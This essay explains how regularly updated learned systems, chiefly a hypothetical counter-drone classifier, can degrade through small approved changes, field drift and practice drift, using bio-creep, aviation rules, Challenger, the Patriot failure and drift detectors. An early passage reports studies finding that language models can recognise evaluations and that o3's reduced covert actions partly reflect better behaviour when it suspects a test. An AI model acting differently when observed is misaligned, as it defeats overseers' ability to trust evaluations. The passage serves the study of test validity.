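A regression test is useful only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that used signals such as steering wheel position to detect an official emissions test, and switched on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

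People wrote that software on purpose, but language models can pick up on signs of a test without anyone designing them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that models behaved better when their reasoning mentioned a possible test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

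If the new version of an analyst's tool is better than the old one at detecting tests, its score can rise while its behaviour in use stays the same or gets worse. Testers can reduce this problem by taking test cases from real work and checking whether small signs of a test, such as an obviously invented place name, change the tool's answers.

A classifier that distinguishes drones from birds can depend on peculiarities of the test recordings. If every hostile drone in the recordings flew over the same test range, the model may have learned to recognise the hill behind the range. It would then pass every regression test that used recordings from that range. Testers can check for this by pasting the drones onto other backgrounds and seeing whether the scores drop.

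### What one comparison catches

A comparison on 10,000 shared recordings catches most sudden failures of the learned component, provided the test set contains the affected objects. If someone installs the wrong weights file, rounding ruins the model's performance at dusk, or a mislabelled batch trains it to classify quadcopters as hostile, the number of mistakes will jump. If both versions fail on the same 60 recordings, the comparison is almost certain to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%. The smallest rise that testers have an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.25 percentage points, from 1.0% to roughly 1.25%. That is above the 1.2% ceiling, so testers must apply the ceiling as a fixed limit on the measured rate, whether or not the change is statistically significant.

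The error rate for rare objects must rise more before the increase is statistically significant. One extra mistake among 500 light aircraft raises their measured error rate by 0.2 percentage points, but a single mistake is never significant on its own.

If the error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, or two extra mistakes per 10,000 recordings, there is about an 8% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. The testers would need about 1.3 million recordings to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A base that records 2,000 non-hostile objects a day would take 21 months to collect that many, and by then the makers would have trained another 21 models.

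## Small approved changes that add up

A rise of 0.02 percentage points does little harm by itself, and few boards would delay a release to measure it. But repeated rises add up, and a board that compares each new version only with the one before never counts the losses it has already accepted.

### How the losses accumulate

Suppose the official had set no 1.2% ceiling for the counter-drone system, and the makers instead allowed each monthly version a false-declaration rate up to 0.5 percentage points higher than the last. The first approved version has a rate of 1.0%, so after twelve more releases the rate could reach 1.0 + 12 × 0.5 = 7.0%. The system would then declare 700 of the 10,000 non-hostile objects in the reference test set hostile, up from 100, even though every version met the rule. If the makers measured the 0.5 points from the first approved version instead, the limit would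 stay at 1.5% however many versions they released.

The 7.0% is the most the rule permits, not a forecast, and someone would probably notice a system that lost half a point every month. Smaller steps are more likely and harder to detect. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.05 points a month, and testers score 6,100 separate non-hostile recordings for each version, enough for an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%. The first step adds about three mistakes to an expected 61. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag that step about 8.5% of the time, and later steps slightly less often, because a higher error rate brings more random variation. Over 24 releases the testers can expect about two alarms, against about one if nothing had changed, so they would have no reason to see a pattern.

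By then the error rate is 2.2%. If the same test compares the current version with the first, it compares about 134 mistakes with 61 and is almost certain to flag the increase. It would already have had an 80% chance of flagging an increase at the tenth release.

Adding up the monthly results is much less precise than comparing directly with the first version. If the testers draw fresh recordings for every comparison, each monthly difference has its own random error. Across 24 monthly differences, these errors combine to about 1.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the rise itself. The direct comparison has a typical error of about 0.2 points.

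### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. Once an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a possible cycle in which a slightly inferior drug passes, becomes the standard treatment, and then serves as the comparison for the next drug.

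The losses can be large because the margins are often wide. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect. If drug A helps 40 more patients in every hundred than a placebo does, drug B must help at least 20 more than placebo. If researchers then set the margin for drug C from drug B alone, C could pass by helping only 10 more, and its successor only five more. According to the study, researchers may also choose wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials.

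One remedy is to keep the original evidence in the comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine-prevention drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo.

### Six ways to approve an update

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether bio-creep would also affect software. The FDA had just proposed plans for changes agreed in advance, but had not specified how to decide which updates to approve under such a plan. The researchers simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, some worse than the old ones.

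They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. (The false-declaration rate of the counter-drone system is 100% minus its specificity.) A new model was acceptable in place of an old one if it was at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. This sounds strict, because every update has to improve something. But consider three models:

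| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| B | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| C | 78.75% | 78.75% |

B is an acceptable replacement for A, since it loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity. C is an acceptable replacement for B, since it loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 of sensitivity. But C is worse than A on both measures, so it could not have replaced A directly.

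The study compared six policies. One approves every update, and another approves none. A third tests each update against the latest approved model, and a fourth tests it against the first approved model. Of these four, only the policy that approves no updates limits how many bad ones get through over time.

The other two policies test an update against every model approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and reject it at the first failure. Each test has some chance of passing a bad update, so a company that submits enough updates will eventually get one through by luck. Both policies therefore limit the expected number of bad approvals. The stricter policy, BAC, sets the limit at 0.2 in a moving window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of that allowance until it drops out of the window. The other, BABR, gives the company a larger allowance when it produces a model that is clearly better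 than the previous best. After four such improvements within a window, the limit rises from 0.2 to 1.0.

The table gives average results from three of the simulations, each of which the researchers ran 50 times.

| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly got worse | Final sensitivity when proposals improved, then fell and rose in turn | Average sensitivity while training data accumulated |
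|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all (BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Compare with all, reward improvement (BABR) | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the first simulation, the company alternated between the two trades that separate A from B and B from C. The policy that compared each update with the latest model approved about nine updates, and both measures fell by about seven points. It failed because its standard declined along with the models. The policies that compared each update with all earlier models approved about one update and lost roughly a point, because the original model stayed in the comparison.

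Comparing each update with the first model alone also prevented most of the loss in that simulation, but the second simulation shows the weakness of this policy. The models started at 69.7% and improved for 15 rounds, which made the first one easy to beat. The policy then approved more than 40 updates, including many that gave up earlier gains. Comparing with the latest model did well here, apparently because the proposals got worse on both measures together and so failed even against their immediate predecessor. That method is most dangerous when a loss on one measure comes with a gain on another, as when the counter-drone system got better with birds and worse with light aircraft.

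The stricter policies delay real improvements. In a simulation where training data accumulated, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or more, but patients had a worse model in the meantime. Average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower under BAC than under comparison with the latest model, and almost ten points lower than if the company had released every proposed update. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 75.3% under BAC, 75.7% under BABR and 77.1% under comparison with the latest model. A hospital can probably tolerate such a delay, but at an air base an enemy may be using it to fly drones past an outdated model.

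The researchers designed the first simulation to produce bio-creep, so it shows that the decline can happen under a sensible-looking rule but doesn't measure how often it happens in real products. The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays much the same.

### Later work on repeated approvals

These policies need new test data for each round. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to judge many updates on a single test set. The developer learns only whether each update passed. Even so, each test depends on which earlier updates passed, so there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible tests across twelve updates. Dividing the 5% risk of a wrong approval equally among them would leave about 0.001% for each, and hardly any good update would pass. The paper's method instead transfers the unused risk from a passed test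 to later ones, and takes into account that successive models tend to make similar mistakes. In the researchers' experiments, it approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still limiting approvals of bad ones. Several of the researchers work at the FDA, which lists the paper under *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, its project on testing frequently updated medical devices.

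*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) deals with patients and clinical practice that change over time. Its procedure adjusts how readily it approves updates according to how well past approvals turned out. It can also let the model abstain and leave a case to a person. If the penalty for abstaining is known and fixed, and conditions don't change too fast, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin. The counter-drone system could abstain by asking the operator to identify an object, but the penalty wouldn't be fixed, because it is low on a quiet night and very high when forty drones arrive at once.

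### How regulators count earlier changes

Aviation regulators have the most experience with long series of changes. In its proposal for the changed product rule, the FAA explained that manufacturers were developing fewer entirely new designs and could make a series of permitted changes to an old one over time. The agency repeated this reason in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), stating that incremental changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

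The rule counts earlier weight increases together with a new one, but FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016) adds that the count goes back only to the last upgrade of the safety requirements for the affected area. This reset is reasonable because the manufacturer has to meet later requirements to get it. A software board that compares each version only with the last one resets the count every month without requiring anything of the developer in return.

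Under the same guidance, a manufacturer that plans to reach a large change through several small ones should tell the FAA at the first application, and the agency then classifies the whole sequence. A series of changes can also add up to a design so different that it needs a new type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design as a whole.

Regulators disagree with industry about what to compare the changed aircraft with in that last case, and their proposals are recommendations rather than rules. In FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), a group of aviation authorities from several countries proposed using the design as first certified as the reference, unless the manufacturer shows that a later aircraft as a whole meets, without exceptions, the requirements in force when the manufacturer applied. An industry committee replied in FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking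 Committee Final Report* (2024), asking for several references on one certificate and a way to keep developing aircraft that had passed the threshold. In July 2026 it offered a compromise in FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), although it still did not generally favour the idea. To get a new reference, a manufacturer would have to prove that the entire product meets one consistent set of requirements, which could date from the original application even if the project overran.

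The authorities also considered setting a date after which nobody could amend an old certificate. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, assessed the costs and benefits and advised against a cutoff, and the FAA group agreed. A cutoff is probably easier to justify for weapon software, since re-examining a model costs far less than redesigning an airliner.

Vehicle rules are weaker, because UN Regulation 156 sets a fixed baseline but doesn't require manufacturers to add up small losses in performance. China's medical regulator comes closer to a suitable rule for learned components. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change if performance differs significantly from the last registered version, however many minor updates the maker has released since. But the difference must be statistically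 significant, so a company with a small test set is less likely to trigger the rule.

### A reference version and a budget for loss

The makers of the counter-drone system can apply all this without complicated mathematics. They keep the first approved version as a permanent reference, along with a computer that can still run it. Each month they score the first version, the version in service and the proposed version on the same recordings. They also score the best model approved so far, so that the system can't slide back to its original performance after a year of progress. A new model should replace that one only if it is clearly better on fresh recordings, since the highest score in a long series is partly luck.

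The official then sets a lifetime budget, the total decline from the first version that the board may accept without coming back for a new decision. The 1.2% ceiling sets this budget at 0.2 percentage points. If each monthly release lost 0.05 points, the budget would last four releases instead of 24. Each type of object needs its own budget, and so do missed hostile drones and the time the model takes to score an object.

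For the light aircraft, each retraining up to model 6 added one mistake, so with a budget of two extra mistakes the board would have had to stop at model 4. Model 4's result might have been due to chance, but stopping would still be acceptable because exhausting the budget only obliges someone to look at the pictures and decide. The budget shouldn't grow because time has passed, and the board should never refill it by simply naming a newer version as the reference.

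Budgets cover only what testers measure. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up many improvements. They suggested that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For the counter-drone system, reviewers would repeat the first approval, including the hazard assessment and legal review, as if the current version were new. MCAS needed this kind of review after Boeing extended it.

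Such reviews are easy to postpone, so the approval should expire, for example after two years or 24 releases. Expiry should block further updates but leave the weapon working, because a base under attack still needs its defences. Programme staff will then have a reason to schedule the review, since they can't release improvements without it. The official who renews the approval also has to accept the total change explicitly, which nobody does when a board approves 24 small changes one at a time.

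### When the old reference no longer fits

A commander could object that the first version is a poor standard after two years, because the enemy flies different drones, the base has moved to the coast, and nobody would put the old model back in service. The last simulation by Feng and colleagues supports the objection. Conditions in it changed so much that the ranking of the models kept reversing, and past results became a bad guide to which model would do better next. The BAC policy averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

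In the published version of the study, Feng and the same co-authors suggest checking for this by tracking the scores of all earlier models over time. If their order stays roughly stable, comparisons with old versions still mean something. The makers can do this by running the first version on recent recordings as well as the original ones. Suppose that after 24 updates they get these false-declaration rates:

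| Version | Recordings from the first approval | Recordings from the past three months |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Model 25 | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Model 1 has not changed, so the rise in its error rate from 1.0% to 3.0% must come from the recordings, most likely because the surroundings have become harder. Model 25 does much better than model 1 on recent recordings, so the updates have been worthwhile, but the system has become worse at something it used to do well. The board can accept the lost accuracy if it concerns desert birds that no longer appear, but should not accept it if it concerns light aircraft, which are still flying and which it is still wrong to shoot down.

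The objection is much stronger for finding hostile drones than for avoiding hitting anything else. Enemy designs go out of date in months, but hitting a light aircraft remains just as harmful, so a limit on that error can outlast several generations of models.

If the mission changes so much that the makers need a new reference, the new version should first have to pass a complete examination, as the aviation authorities require. The testers should also run the old and new references on both old and new recordings, and the record should include the total change since the first version. Otherwise a programme could drift by replacing its reference every year.

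### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The first version of the software is easy to archive, but it is harder to preserve the way people worked when the official approved it. Two books about accidents explain how working practices can change without anyone deciding to change them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Under the shuttle's design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They analysed the damage, calculated that the ring still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. When erosion appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted.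 Then gas got past the first ring in some joints, and they accepted that too, partly because each joint had a second ring behind the first.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and their reviews documented a reason for every flight, but their idea of normal changed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it, and the shuttle took off at about 36 degrees.

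Critics think this explanation excuses the managers too much. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power, since managers under pressure to launch had overruled engineers who saw the danger. The engineers' warnings support Perrow. Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol had written in a July 1985 memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe with loss of life, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan's account explains the four years of approvals better than the decision on the evening before the launch. The earlier years matter more for understanding gradual change, because by that evening the engineers had to argue against their own record of accepting the risk.

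### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters, and the crew of the American radar aircraft responsible for controlling the area did not intervene. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

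The operation had run for three years without such an accident, and each unit had adjusted the rules to suit its own work. Fighters were supposed to check the zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters routinely went in first because their missions required it. Inside the zone, the helicopters used a different radio frequency from the fighters and transmitted the wrong code for one of the systems that identify friendly aircraft. Radar aircraft crews had come to see helicopters as someone else's responsibility. These habits caused no trouble while the units worked separately, but proved deadly when the units met, because each assumed that the others were following the original plan.

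Snook's explanation is more useful than Vaughan's for a system that several units share. The makers, the operators and the unit that flies friendly drones may each depart from procedure for a good reason, and none of them can see how the departures fit together. But drift doesn't explain why the fighter pilots misidentified helicopters they had flown past. Snook's separate explanation is that they saw what they expected to see in an unclear picture. Nancy Leveson's analysis of the same accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) points more directly to a remedy, because it puts more weight on missing controls and feedback. For example, nobody made sure that the Army and the Air Force worked from the same orders.

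Both books also start from a disaster and work backwards, which makes the path to it look clearer than it was. Many organisations depart from their manuals for years without an accident. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that work often succeeds because of such adjustments. An auditor who treats every departure as misconduct will therefore be wrong fairly often, and crews will soon learn to hide their departures.

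### Audits that could reveal practice drift

Practice drift multiplies the effect of release drift. Suppose operators at first stop 90% of wrong launches, so 100 false declarations lead to ten launches. Two years later, the software makes 220 false declarations among the same number of objects, and operators, who now rarely look at the camera picture, stop only 60%. That leads to 88 wrong launches, nearly nine times as many as before, because there are 2.2 times as many false declarations and operators let through four times the share. Neither a software test nor a staff inspection would reveal the full increase on its own.

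Reading the manual and the training certificates won't reveal the change, since both can be in order. Airlines have a better method, the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record how crews deal with problems. The observations are confidential, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers see. People still behave more carefully when someone is watching, so the results are probably too favourable. At the air base, observers could record how often operators check the camera picture before they allow a launch, and compare that rate with the rate in the tests the official used to approve the system.

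Snook's case suggests following one event through every unit involved. The auditors could take a friendly drone's flight and ask who knew about it, which code it transmitted, what the operator saw and what each person expected the others to do. Auditing one unit at a time would have missed most of what went wrong over Iraq.

To find what Vaughan described, auditors need a list of every anomaly the programme has accepted, with the original expectation beside it. For the booster seals, that expectation would have remained "no erosion" even as erosion became familiar. New staff are another good source because they have just learned the written procedure. After a month, auditors can ask them which parts of their training their colleagues told them to ignore.

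When an audit finds that operators have departed from the procedure, the commander can restore it or ask the board to change it. If operators no longer check the picture because six seconds is too short during a busy shift, reminding them again to follow the manual won't help. The board should treat the way they work now as a proposed change and have testers measure how many wrong launches it allows.

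## Watching the fielded system for slow change

Reference versions and loss budgets work only when someone proposes a new version. Between releases, field drift can still make the counter-drone system worse, for example when sea salt slowly clouds the camera lens. Some programs also accumulate small errors as they run, so a version that works well for an hour can fail after four days.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

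On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The American Patriot air-defence system did not fire at the missile, which killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the system's computer kept time.

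After a Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer predicts where the object will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, then converted the count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, so each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so after running that long the clock was about 0.34 seconds behind.

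| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Short runs had hidden the Patriot's clock error. The Army had designed the system to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. They also faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound, which made the same clock error matter more. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

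An earlier repair may have made the error worse. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Robert Skeel explained that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the program but not others. If both times in the calculation had contained the same error, most of it would have cancelled.

The Army had two weeks' warning from Israeli data, which reached the Patriot project office on February 11 and showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous operation. Officials there told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50% after about 20 hours. Officials did not use the Israeli data to calculate this limit, and they assumed that other units did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

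They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow to arrange.

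Better records might have revealed the problem sooner. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis used them, which is why the warning came from Israel. But the lack of a specific time limit did more harm than the lack of data, because an order to restart every eight hours would probably have prevented the failure and taken a few minutes a day.

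The clock error grew at a constant rate, so one measurement was enough to predict it. A learned component's error rate rarely changes so regularly, and engineers need statistics to tell a real change from random variation.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

Engineers can watch three things in a fielded system: what goes into it, what comes out, and how often it is wrong.

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because nobody has to know what each object was. A computer can compare this week's objects with those in the approval tests by size, speed and brightness. A large difference means that the old test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't prove that the system has become worse. For example, twice as many gulls may cause no trouble if the model recognises gulls well. An input test can also miss a serious change. If the enemy begins to arm a common delivery drone, the objects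 look the same, but the correct classification for some of them has changed.

The outputs, such as the share of objects declared hostile, are just as easy to record but harder to interpret. Suppose 10,000 objects pass the base in five days, 100 of them hostile, and the system declares 95 of those hostile along with 1% of the rest, for a total of 194 declarations. If the number of hostile objects doubles, the total rises to 288. If the rate of false declarations doubles instead, it rises to 293. A commander who sees only the total cannot tell which change occurred.

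Only the error rate shows directly whether the system has become worse. Measuring it requires finding out what the objects actually were, which may take days or be impossible. A sensible programme therefore monitors inputs and outputs for early warnings and uses its limited capacity for investigation to measure the error rate.

### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for use in factories. It keeps a running score that rises after each mistake and falls slightly after each correct result. A few mistakes close together raise the score only briefly, but a lasting increase in the rate of mistakes raises it until it reaches an alarm threshold.

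The makers of the counter-drone system want to know if the rate of false declarations doubles from 1% to 2%. They use only non-hostile objects whose identity someone has established. After each one, they update the score *S*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *w*)

The value of *w* depends on whether the system was right:

- After a false declaration, *w* = ln(0.02 / 0.01) = 0.693.
- After a correct result, *w* = ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.0102.

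Each value is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the 2% rate than at the 1% rate. A false declaration is twice as likely at 2%, so it counts strongly toward a change, while a correct result counts weakly against one. If the score starts at zero, one false declaration raises it to 0.69. Forty correct results lower it to 0.29, and another false declaration raises it to 0.98. A hundred correct results would then bring it back to zero, where it stays until the next mistake. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't push it low enough to hide a later decline.

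The makers set the alarm at a score of 5. At a 2% rate, the score rises on average by 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039 per case, so it takes about 5 / 0.0039 ≈ 1,300 cases to reach the alarm. At a 1% rate, the score falls by about 0.0031 per case on average, and only an unlucky run of mistakes can cause an alarm. The average interval between these false alarms is about

(*e*⁵ − 5 − 1) / 0.0031 ≈ 46,000 cases.

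These figures are approximations. A fuller calculation allows for the floor at zero and for the last mistake carrying the score past 5. It gives about 1,100 cases to detect the change and 58,000 between false alarms, so the simple figures slightly overstate the first number and slightly understate the second.

If the makers can find out the truth about only one object in twenty, the delay grows from 1,300 objects to about 26,000. At a base that sees 2,000 non-hostile objects a day, that delay lasts 13 days instead of less than one. By then the system will have made about 520 false declarations, twice as many as at the old rate.

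Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the rate rises only to 1.2%, the ceiling the official set, the same test needs roughly 12,000 known cases, or four months at one object in twenty. The makers can design the test around 1.2% instead and lower the alarm threshold to about 2.5, which keeps false alarms about as rare. This cuts the delay to just under three months. A programme can run both versions at once, one for sudden changes and one for slow ones, if it accepts somewhat more false alarms.

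Combining data from several bases also helps. With forty bases, 26,000 objects pass in about eight hours. But if the rate doubles at only one of them, the combined rate rises from 1% to just 1.025%, so each base still needs its own test.

### An adaptive window and an input test

Unlike CUSUM, ADWIN, an adaptive-window method that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, does not require engineers to choose in advance the size of the increase they want to catch. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, it discards older results and raises an alarm. While the error rate stays steady, the window keeps growing, which makes the comparison more sensitive.

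Detecting small changes requires a lot of data. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the number of cases ADWIN needs after a change grows with the inverse square of the change in error rate, so detecting an increase half as large takes about four times as many cases. With common settings, ADWIN would need roughly 3,000 known cases to detect the counter-drone system's false declarations doubling from 1% to 2%. That is more than twice as many as CUSUM would need, because ADWIN doesn't require the size of the increase to be specified in advance.

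*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tests ADWIN and CUSUM on artificial data that changed gradually, using the mistakes of three classifiers. With the simplest classifier, ADWIN took 518 cases on average to detect a change and CUSUM took 2,858. ADWIN missed 40% of the changes and CUSUM missed 60%. But ADWIN raised a false alarm about every 9,700 cases, compared with about every 91,000 for CUSUM. With the other two classifiers, the miss rates were lower, at 20% to 40%, but ADWIN still raised false alarms much more often.

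Average delays like these can make a detector look better than it is. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that a common measure of delay counts only the changes a detector found. A method that catches only the obvious changes can therefore have a short average delay. In a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, Iovine and colleagues found that gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones. They used each detector's default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

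The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares inputs, so it doesn't need the correct answers. For a feature such as speed, it finds the speed at which the share of slower objects differs most between the reference data and the recent data. Suppose that speed is 10 metres per second, and that 30% of objects in the approval tests flew slower than this, compared with 45% of this week's 200 objects. With a large reference set, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this gap of 15 points raises an alarm.

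Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data. When the data had not really changed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days out of 30, with daily batches of 50 to 500 records. When people's recorded ages gradually shifted, it raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days. The population stability index, which banks often use, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200.

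Readers should treat the low false-alarm figure for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with some caution. If engineers test 14 independent features every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh reports identical figures with and without a correction for this, so the software may have applied the correction in both cases. A programme that monitors many features should check its own false-alarm rate on stable data before relying on the test.

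Oda (2026), in *What Changed*, shows the main weakness of input tests. D3, a method that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, raised no false alarms and detected changed inputs within 1,000 cases, but it missed every change in the right answers when the inputs stayed the same. ADWIN missed 60% of one kind of change in the right answers, and took between 56 and 5,320 cases to detect the changes it did find. Oda was testing a new detector that compares old and recent data directly instead of relying on a model's mistakes. It checks separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers for the same inputs. The new detector missed no changes and raised no false alarms, although 40 runs on artificial data are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

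When Oda delayed the correct answers by 1,000 cases, the new detector detected changes in those answers exactly 1,000 cases later. The delay did not affect its detection of changed inputs. This is a good reason to run an input test alongside CUSUM on the counter-drone system, as long as nobody treats an input test that raises no alarm as evidence that the model still works.

The length of the comparison period matters for every method. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that slow drift needs larger windows than fast drift. A test that compares this week with last week can miss slow drift, just as a board can miss gradual change if it compares each version only with the one before. At least one comparison should therefore use a fixed period soon after the first approval as its baseline.

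### How carmakers and airlines monitor their fleets

Each safety performance indicator in a UL 4600 safety case is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim. If a company claims that its cars rarely fail to notice cyclists, it might count how often a car first detects a cyclist at less than 20 metres. Exceeding the limit undermines the claim even if nobody has been hurt. For the counter-drone system, a useful indicator would be how often operators had to stop a launch at a light aircraft.

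Regulators learn mostly from incidents. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports help regulators find new kinds of failure but are poor at measuring slow change. A rise from ten crashes in March to twelve in April means little unless the regulator also knows how far the cars drove and on what kinds of road.

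Reporting also depends on the companies' honesty. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A weapon programme can reduce this risk by sending logs straight to the independent reviewers, before anyone in the programme summarises them.

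Airlines have a better way to detect slow change. Under flight-data monitoring, a computer reads the recordings of ordinary flights and flags events such as an approach that was too fast. Analysts also collect the same measurements from every flight, even those with no event. If the average speed just before landing rises by two knots over a year, they can see the trend before any aircraft exceeds a limit. Many airlines let only a few trusted people, often including a pilots' representative, identify the crew in a recording, because pilots who feared punishment would resist the programme.

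The makers of the counter-drone system can copy this by recording the scores of objects they can identify with certainty, such as the base's own drones. Suppose the survey drone's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in six months. With the threshold at 0.85, the system may not yet have made any false declarations, but engineers have good reason to investigate. Airlines have an advantage because an aircraft's instruments record its true speed, while the counter-drone system's log doesn't show what an unknown object really was.

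### The monitoring duties in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense requires monitoring of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that skip senior review. The service that owns a weapon must arrange monitoring to identify when changes in the weapon's design or operating environment call for more testing. The director of the operational test office sets standards for collecting data after fielding, so testers and programmes share responsibility for noticing drift in the field.

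Weapons that go through senior review face a more specific requirement. Before fielding, officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use", which covers both field drift and practice drift. But the counter-drone system is probably exempt from senior review, so those officials would not check whether anyone monitors its inputs or its operators.

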